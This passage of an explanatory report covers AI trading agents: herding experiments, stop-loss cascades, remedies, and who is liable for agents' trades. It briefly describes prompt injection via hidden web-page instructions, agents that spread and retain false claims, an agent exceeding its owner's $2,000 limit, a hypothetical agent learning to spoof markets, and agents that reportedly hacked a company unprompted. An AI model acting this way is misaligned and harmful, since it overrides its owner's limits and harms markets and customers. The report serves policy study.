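If the price slips to $46, all ten stop-losses trigger together. The first agent sells at $46, the second at $45.50 and the tenth at $41.50, which leaves the price at $41. The average loss is $250, and the last agent to sell loses $340, more than twice what its owner planned for. Selling together costs the ten owners an extra $900 in total, even if the price returns to $46 an hour later.

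If the stop-losses were a dollar apart, from $46 down to $37, the first sale would lower the price only to $45.50 and would not trigger the second stop-loss, at $45. But the owner with the $37 stop-loss would risk losing 26% instead of 8%.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a general formula for this kind of feedback. If every 1% fall makes agents sell enough to lower the price by another *κ*%, then:

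total fall = first fall / (1 − *κ*)

When *κ* is 0.5, a 1% fall becomes 2%, and when *κ* is 0.8, it becomes 5%. When *κ* is 1 or more, the selling doesn't stop by itself. The formula assumes that every share sold moves the price by the same amount. If later sales move it less, as in the square-root approximation, the fall is more likely to stop by itself.

### What 200 agents bought and sold

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether agents choose the same trades. In its experiment, 200 agents each started with $100,000 of simulated money and traded at live US prices for seven trading days, from 1 to 9 October. Their orders could not move prices, so the experiment shows how similar the agents' decisions were but not how those decisions would have affected a market.

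Fifty agents ran on each of four models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol), in five groups of ten per model. In one group, the agents worked in isolation. Three groups had message boards and differed in whether the agents competed and whether they could wake each other with a request. In the fifth, agents could read each other's notes. Nobody told the agents to agree or to copy each other, and each controlled only its own account.

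The accounts' combined value rose 0.62%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, gained 1.86%. Only 35 of the 200 accounts beat the fund. The agents made about $122,000 on energy shares and lost about $112,000 on chip shares.

To measure how similar two accounts were, the researchers took the smaller of the two weights for each stock and added them up, leaving out SPY. If one account holds 20% in a chip stock and 10% in an oil company, and the other holds 15% in the chip stock and no oil, their overlap is 15%. These are the averages over the seven days:

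| Model | Isolated group | Message boards | Shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 30% to 34% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 20% to 44% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 15% to 31% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% | 0% to 18% | 1% |

DeepSeek agents overlapped more when they communicated, and so did Grok agents on the message boards. Opus agents overlapped even without communicating. All 50 of them bought TSM, the Taiwanese chipmaker, 46 of them on the first day, and five agents in the isolated group bought it at the same price in the same second. Having the same model, instructions and news was enough to produce this overlap.

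Grok's shared-notes group had the highest return of the 20 groups, 2.33%. At least five of its agents wrote that their peers' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy them, though they didn't always stick to this. The worst group, on one of Grok's message boards, lost 1.72%, and all ten of its agents had traded chip stocks. Choosing different stocks from peers won't always lead to higher returns. If chip shares had risen that week, the crowded groups would probably have done better.

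The agents also tended to sell around the same time. In the communicating groups, 40% to 91% of sales came within 30 minutes of another group member's sale of the same stock, compared with 14% to 53% in the isolated groups. Stop-losses explain little of this, since they accounted for only 37 of the 314 matching sales in the communicating groups. But the ten-agent example is realistic. On one Opus board, eight of the ten agents set their TSM stop-losses at exactly $440, and on a Sol board, five agents' TSM stop-losses triggered within 11 minutes of each other.

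The agents started each morning in close to random order, so some saw a group member's new post before trading and others did not. Seeing the post made an agent 7 percentage points more likely to repeat an eight-word phrase from it, but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades. Trading rules spread more slowly. The three that Fayaz and colleagues traced took one to four trading days to reach nearly every agent in a group.

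The experiment had only one group for each combination of model and communication method, so it can't establish that communication caused the extra overlap. The sales data are stronger evidence because all 16 communicating groups had a higher share of matching sales than the isolated group that used the same model.

### When the shared information is right, and when it is wrong

Agents that agree can make a market work better if their information is accurate. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in one asset whose fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Language-model agents saw a noisy estimate of the fair value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each of the 100 rounds, the price moved according to the balance of orders:

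new price = old price + *δ* × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

A larger *δ* means a thinner market. As agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to fair value. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and fair value was $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in every round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that saw an estimate of $120 and believed the comments would put the value at $92 to $96, so it would sell at $100 when it should buy. The more agents there were, the further the price strayed. When all the traders were agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as when all were random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction just 42% of the time, whereas all three models always did so when the comments were neutral.

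This was a harsh test because the agents kept receiving comments with instructions to trade on the lower value, and the market had no better-informed investors to trade against them. False information may not last as long in practice. In the 200-agent experiment, a DeepSeek agent reported a new attack on US soldiers in Kuwait as a reason to keep its energy shares, and a second agent repeated the claim within two and a half minutes. Another agent checked, found that the attack had happened in March, and posted a correction five minutes later. The first agent received the correction but still described the attack as new in its notes three days later.

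The title of the paper by Ross and colleagues relies mainly on a separate test, in which seven models each responded to the same 64 market situations. The researchers removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and fair value explained, and compared what was left. These remainders were more alike between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same developer made no measurable difference. If the remainders have a typical correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average across *N* agents is:

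variance of the average = variance for one agent × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *N*]

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to what the researchers found, averaging ten agents' forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of one agent's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 50%. If the errors were unrelated, averaging a thousand would reduce it to 0.1%.

The link with capability is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Most of the models were also small.

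### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study herding, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The simulation will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones that run on language models. The partners want to learn how the models interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The comparison is useful because fixed rules can cause herding too, as identical stop-losses do.

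BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report, and wants to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. It lists the project as ongoing and has published no results.

The risk still seems to be mostly in the future. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve also raised concerns about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

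### Would a wider choice of models help?

If most agents run on one model, spreading them across several can make their portfolios more varied, but it doesn't guarantee independent research. In the 200-agent experiment, Sol agents kept an average of 82% of their money in SPY, while Grok agents kept 6%. The agents still all delegated research to the same few models, whichever model made the final decision.

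Mixing models can also make a market unstable. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset with a fair value of 60. The price depended on their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents expect a price of 100, the actual price is about 98, so a wrong forecast that they all share nearly comes true. With a mix of models, the same set-up sometimes settled near 60 and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, even when most of the models did not tend to form bubbles. Advanced models began to follow trends when the agents around them did, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

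Kohli compared several remedies in a simulation of AI-managed accounts that held 5% of a market of 20 large US stocks. Many of the accounts automatically cut their holdings when volatility rose or after a 15% loss. Without any remedy, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by more than about 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how much each remedy changed that figure:

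| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers instead of one dominant one | About 0 |
| Different risk settings for different accounts | −52% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' combined trading | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Having more providers made no difference because the agents mostly acted on their opinions by moving money from one stock to another, while the risk rules made them sell everything at once. Having more providers did limit the damage when one provider's model went wrong. A false signal lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached the 80% of agents that used the dominant provider, and by 0.19% when it reached only the agents that used one of ten equal providers.

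The simulation may underestimate the value of varied models. Its agents were simple programs whose risk rules did not depend on the provider, so changing providers could not make those rules more varied. Real models from different providers might react differently to the same loss.

Different settings worked well for rules that respond to volatility. For rules that respond to losses, which are closer to stop-losses, different settings had no clear effect, but spreading sales over five days reduced the falls by 34%. Kohli suggests that the clients' different portfolios already made their loss limits trigger at different times. Varying the settings would help more with ten otherwise identical stop-losses on one stock. Selling over five days also leaves the owner holding part of a falling position for longer.

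### Halting the whole market

US exchanges already halt trading when the whole market falls 7% in a day. Kohli included this rule, but it did not prevent large losses. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of about 40%. Together, the three remedies reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points. The agents did not deepen the slower decline of 2008, so the danger seems greatest in fast crashes. A market-wide halt also does not protect a single thinly traded stock, such as the one that fell 18% in the ten-agent example.

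Another option is a halt aimed at agents. Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. A halt aimed at agents could act sooner, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. It would also stop agents that would have bought. The simulations by Ross and colleagues suggest that well-informed agents help bring a price back to fair value. An agent that expects a halt also has a reason to sell before it begins.

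A cap on agents' combined trading is less drastic. Kohli's cap limited agents' orders to 10% of normal daily volume once they exceeded 20%. Used alone, it took effect on about 15% of days, which would interfere with a lot of ordinary trading. Combined with different risk settings and slower selling, it took effect on only 0.7% of days.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) proposes a bigger change, which is to divide markets so that a human fallback remains. People could then presumably keep trading if the agents had to stop.

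### Reporting what agents hold

The funds that lost money together in August 2007 could not see how many others held the same positions. An agent's owner can't see this either, but regulators could find out by adding up agents' positions and orders across firms.

Kohli tested whether such totals give useful warning, using 240 simulated markets. A measure based on agents' total orders, market volatility and how far orders move prices explained 56% of the variation in later agent-driven falls. The concentration of model providers explained none of it. A regulator would therefore learn more from order totals than from a list of the models that firms use. However, the measure and the test data come from the same simulation, and nobody yet has enough data on real agents to check the measure.

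Firms could add random noise to the totals they report to avoid revealing any client's trades. With 10 million clients, the noise did not change how well the cap worked. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the cap reduced the falls by 24% instead of 41%, and it took effect on many more days.

Fayaz and colleagues suggest showing each agent what the others hold. This could help agents avoid crowded trades. On one Opus board, seven agents posted the prices at which they would sell part of their TSM shares, and three chose higher prices than the others so that the group would not sell all at once. TSM never reached those prices, so the plan went untested. Sharing holdings could also encourage copying, and DeepSeek's communicating groups overlapped more than its isolated one. Reporting holdings only to a regulator avoids that risk.

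Until such reports exist, an owner can choose a position size by assuming that others will sell first. In the ten-agent example, that means planning for a sale at $41.50 instead of $46. To keep the loss below $160, the owner would hold 18 shares instead of 40.

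## Who is responsible for an agent's trades

Suppose an owner tells a trading agent never to put more than $2,000 into one stock. The agent misreads the instruction and buys 160 shares of ROAR at $50, for $8,000. The price falls to $46, the agent sells, and the account loses $640. If the agent had obeyed, it would have bought 40 shares and lost $160, so the mistake accounts for the other $480.

Nobody can sue or fine software, so a person or a company has to bear the loss. That could be the customer, the broker that accepted the order, the developer that built the agent, or the provider of the language model behind it. One party can have two of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both the developer and the model provider when a customer connects ChatGPT directly to a brokerage account, and a customer who writes the agent's code is also its developer.

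### What the customer accepts

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the full $640. By opening an account for an agent, the customer authorises it to trade, and Robinhood treats every investment decision the agent makes as the customer's own. The customer must also review the account's activity and make sure the agent is working as intended. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents and is not responsible for losses from their decisions.

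Few people would object to the customer bearing the $160 loss, since customers who pick a losing stock themselves also bear the loss. Making the customer bear the $480 is harder to justify, because the customer gave a clear instruction and had little way of knowing how reliably the model would follow it.

Approving each order could weaken the customer's position further. Robinhood's own assistant can't trade until the customer confirms the order, and its terms make the customer "solely responsible" for checking the details, including price and quantity. An owner who confirmed an order for 160 shares would find it hard to blame anyone else for the size.

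These terms divide losses between Robinhood and its customer. They can't change either party's duties to regulators, and they don't settle whether the customer has a claim against the developer or the model's provider.

### What a broker cannot disclaim

The US Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or FINRA's rules. A broker can refuse responsibility for an agent's choice of stock, but it keeps its legal duties for the orders it handles.

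One of these is best execution, the duty to look for the best price reasonably available. If other traders are offering ROAR at $50.02 and the broker carelessly fills the order at $50.10, the customer overpays by $12.80 on 160 shares. The broker is responsible for that whether a person or an agent chose the trade. Brokers must also keep records, protect customers' information, guard against money laundering, and check orders under the market access rule. The order checks would probably have allowed the $8,000 purchase, because the customer had the money and the price was normal.

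The duty to supervise is harder to reconcile with Robinhood's disclaimer. FINRA (2025) explains in its oversight report for 2026 that a firm needs a supervisory system tailored to its business, and lists watching customers' trades for signs of manipulation as an effective practice. A broker that opens a channel for agents has changed its business, so its supervision should presumably cover that channel, even if the broker never examines how an individual agent reasons.

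Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, could matter more for the $480. It requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Robinhood calls its agent accounts self-directed and says that its sample instructions are not recommendations. If it recommended nothing, the duty does not apply. But it may be hard to tell what counts as a recommendation. DX's agents favoured contracts on the platform's list of top gainers, so a broker could influence what agents buy without recommending anything to a person.

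A broker is responsible for more when it supplies the agent itself, as Robinhood now does in addition to letting customers connect outside agents. FINRA expects firms to supervise work that they outsource and suggests that they assess how their vendors use generative AI. If a broker builds its agent on another company's model, that company is the broker's vendor. When customers bring their own agents, the model's provider works for the customer, and the broker can more easily say that a mistake was outside its control. A broker's responsibility for the same misreading of a $2,000 limit could therefore depend on who supplied the agent.

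Even if the broker were clearly in breach, the customer would not automatically get their money back. A regulator might fine the broker, but the customer would still have to show that the breach caused the loss.

Fraud makes it harder to decide whether a customer authorised a trade. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as instructions in a web page to put all its cash into an obscure stock. A customer whose password is stolen can say that the thief placed the order, but here the customer's own agent placed it, using the customer's permission to trade. The customer never wanted this trade, yet Robinhood's terms put the risk of any order from the agent on the customer.

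### Whether the developer is giving investment advice

The US Investment Advisers Act generally covers anyone who, for pay and as a business, advises others about securities. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests first. If that duty applied to the developer of the ROAR agent, the customer would have a stronger basis for complaint than the terms of a software subscription provide.

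Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog in July 2026, say it is unsettled whether a fully autonomous system that recommends or places trades is giving investment advice. If it is, it is also unclear whether the adviser is the developer, the platform that deploys the system, or the firm that licenses it to customers. The lawyers think the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow.

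Responsibility for a trade might depend on how much the customer delegates. When a customer says "buy $100 of ROAR after every 2% fall", the customer has chosen the stock, amount and condition, and the software carries out that decision. When the customer asks for the best opportunity in semiconductors, the software makes a judgement that people usually pay an adviser for. An agent that has read the customer's balances and past trades also looks more like a personal adviser than like a newsletter that sends everyone the same tips.

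SEC staff drew a similar distinction for crypto software in a statement on 13 April 2026, which describes when a website or app that helps people trade crypto securities can operate without registering as a broker. According to Baker Botts' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration*, the statement covers software that turns details chosen by the user into a command for the user's own wallet. It is non-binding and lasts five years, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The statement would not protect the developer of the ROAR agent, because ROAR is an ordinary share in a brokerage account. Even a crypto version of the trade would fit the statement poorly, because the agent chose the stock and the quantity itself.

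The model's provider is usually further from the trade than the developer. It may sell the same model to thousands of software companies without knowing which ones use it to buy shares. But if an update from the provider made the model worse at following numerical limits, the provider may be the only party that could have prevented the mistake.

The customer would also have to prove where the mistake came from. The instruction may have been ambiguous, the developer's software may have dropped it from the text sent to the model, or the model may have failed to follow it. FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. That could help, although Robinhood doesn't audit the agents. For a loss of $480, expert evidence would cost far more than the customer could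 recover.

### When nobody intended to manipulate the market

An agent's trades can also harm other people, and the customer may then be the one accused. Suppose an agent has five futures contracts to sell. It posts orders to buy 50 contracts slightly below the market price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The agent sells its five contracts at the higher price and cancels the 50 buy orders.

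If a person did this deliberately, it would be spoofing, which under US commodities law means placing an order while planning to cancel it before anyone can fill it. Cancelling an order is normally legal. Another trader could post the same 50 orders, want the contracts, and cancel a second later because of bad news. The exchange's records could look identical in both cases, so the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the orders.

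An agent might arrive at this pattern because it tends to make money, even if its owner has never heard of spoofing. Many fraud and manipulation rules require scienter, roughly an intent to deceive or knowledge of the deception. The Husch Blackwell lawyers say it is unclear who, if anyone, has that state of mind when an autonomous agent makes the decision. They note that the CFTC, the US futures regulator, has consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading, but that it is uncertain how those precedents apply to a system that generates and withdraws orders by its own logic. In December 2024 CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules cover AI, but did not explain how the parts that depend on intent would apply.

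The same problem can arise with wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to create a false impression of activity. Public lets a customer run two agents with opposite plans for the same stock. If one agent bought shares that the other was selling, the result could look like a wash trade, though the customer might not have intended to mislead anyone or even know that the trade had happened.

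Recklessness may close part of the gap, because one of the CFTC's main anti-fraud rules covers reckless conduct as well as intentional conduct. An owner who sees the agent cancel large orders every day just after selling at a better price, and leaves it running because it is profitable, would have trouble claiming innocence. The same might be true of a developer who had received complaints about the pattern. It would be harder to call an owner reckless the first time the agent did this.

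An agent's written reasoning doesn't by itself settle who is responsible for its trades. A note such as "post large bids to push the price up" would be damaging evidence, especially if the owner had read it, but it is still the output of software, and a court would have to connect it to a person or a firm. An innocent note proves little, because models' explanations often leave out what influenced their decisions.

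Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether the law could use a substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Hall raises the question because OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction.

Robinhood's customers agree to "assume all risk" for their agents' trades. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell read this as suggesting that the user is responsible for civil, regulatory and even criminal violations by the AI. Although a contract can require a customer to cover a loss, agreeing to it doesn't give the customer the intent required for a criminal offence.

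### What US regulators have said

SEC Chairman Atkins favours applying existing principles to AI. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026), he called it a mistake to treat AI as needing an entirely new regulatory regime. He said firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. He also acknowledged that opaque models make decisions harder to understand and that errors could spread quickly if many firms use the same tools.

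That principle works well for a hedge fund that runs its own agent. It is less helpful for the ROAR trade, because Robinhood could reply that the customer deployed the agent and Robinhood only carried out the agent's order.

FINRA takes a similar view of the law. Its 2026 oversight report says that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The report warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and asks firms to consider where people should oversee agents and how to restrict what agents can do. It creates no new legal requirements and deals with agents that firms use themselves. In January, FINRA asked firms to describe how they were approaching the technology, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

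House Democrats pressed the SEC for more specific answers on 23 June, four weeks after Robinhood's launch. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), contains 13 questions. The main ones are:

- Did the SEC approve agentic trading, or give any broker or developer formal guidance about it?
- Does it require safeguards such as limits on funding, positions and order sizes?
- Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce any of the broker's duties?
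- What liability do developers have, and when must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
- Must agents, or the people who control them, act in the customer's best interest?
- Has the SEC assessed herding, false information and prompt-injection attacks?
- Does Congress need to change the law?

The letter also asks the SEC to revisit the issues in a 2023 proposal, which the SEC never adopted, on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software. A model's training data could bias it towards certain companies or products, and the customer would have no easy way to notice.

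The lawmakers asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, and the SEC does not appear to have published one since. It may have answered privately.

In October, the SEC's investment management director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). On 23 October, the SEC (2026) listed "super intelligence" among the emerging technologies that its examiners will look at over the next year, but its announcement did not mention agentic trading. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that brokers also face new reviews under Regulation Best Interest. These examinations cover more than 34,000 registered firms, including brokers and advisers,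 but not a model provider that has never had to register.

The SEC also scheduled a public roundtable on "super intelligence" for 9 November to inform possible future action, according to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026). None of this clarifies whether a broker's duties change when a customer connects an agent.

FINRA's next annual report came out on 7 December. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

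The last suggestion is not a ban, and it seems to be aimed at agents that firms use in their own work. But brokers are inviting customers' agents to place trades. A broker that does this and follows the suggestion would keep an agent it had chosen and tested away from its trading systems, while accepting orders from outside agents it had never examined.

### The UK, the EU and international bodies

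Breeden, at the Bank of England, is less confident that current rules are enough. In the June speech on agents, Breeden said regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient, because nobody designed them with autonomous agents in mind. Breeden also thinks that having a person in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic, and says regulators may need better ways to assign accountability.

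Responsibility for trades is easy to assign when a person confirms every order, because that person made the decision. Otherwise, it has to depend on other facts, such as who selected the agent, who set its limits and who could have stopped it.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority are exploring these questions with experts from finance, technology and universities. The UK Treasury also plans to consult on payments by AI agents. Breeden sees dispute handling and liability for mistaken transactions as major issues for such payments. A card company can often refund a mistaken purchase, but a filled share order is harder to undo because the other party has done nothing wrong and may already have sold the shares.

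Breeden also cites work by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the world's major economies. On 10 June the FSB opened a consultation on "sound practices for the responsible adoption" of AI. FSB guidance has no legal force until national authorities adopt it in their own rules, so it would not determine who pays for the ROAR trade.

Under the EU's RTS 6, an investment firm remains fully responsible for meeting the rules even when it buys its trading software or outsources the work. An EU fund that licensed the ROAR agent could not pass its regulatory duties to the developer. But RTS 6 doesn't cover private customers, so it doesn't determine who bears the $480 loss.

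EU law is clearer on the spoofing example because the Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effects. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator could therefore act over the 50 buy orders without proving that anyone meant to cancel them. Criminal penalties still generally depend on intent. An effects-based rule gives owners a strong reason to watch what their agents do, but it can also penalise someone who could not have foreseen the behaviour.

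### Existing duties or new rules

The case for relying on existing duties is strongest when a regulated firm runs the agent. The firm chose the software, can test it and can switch it off, and regulators can already examine and fine the firm. Regulators held Knight responsible even though its router acted without instructions from a person. Detailed rules about language models could also become outdated within a year or two. A special rule for agents would have to define them, and a broad definition could cover the simple stop-loss orders that investors have used for decades.

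This argument is weaker for agents that customers connect themselves. The House Democrats say that AI developers have so far operated largely outside securities regulation, even though their systems make or enable investment decisions. Brokers disclaim responsibility for the agents, and customers can't inspect the models. Each party can plausibly say that another was better placed to prevent a mistake. The Husch Blackwell lawyers compare this with the dispute over whether developers of crypto protocols are liable for how people use them. Years of litigation produced no definitive answer to that question, and the lawyers expect a similar dispute over agents unless Congress provides a clearer framework.

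Making brokers pay for every agent's mistakes would have drawbacks. A broker that had to cover the $480 would probably accept only a few approved agents, charge more, or close the connection. Some customers would then go back to the unofficial connections that Robinhood says its product replaces, where the broker may not know that an agent is trading.

Atkins's own example suggests that regulators may rely on existing duties only at first. When electronic trading systems spread in the late 1990s, the SEC first dealt with them through letters to individual firms, then wrote a regulation for them after several years. The dispute over agents may therefore be partly about when to write new rules. Waiting lets regulators see which problems are real, but customers bear most of the losses in the meantime.

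The SEC could close some of the gaps without a new regulatory regime. It could say whether a broker's duties change when a customer connects an agent, and when choosing a stock for someone counts as advice. It could also require brokers to let customers set an order limit that the agent can't change. With a $2,000 limit, the broker's software would have rejected the order for 160 shares, whoever was to blame for it.
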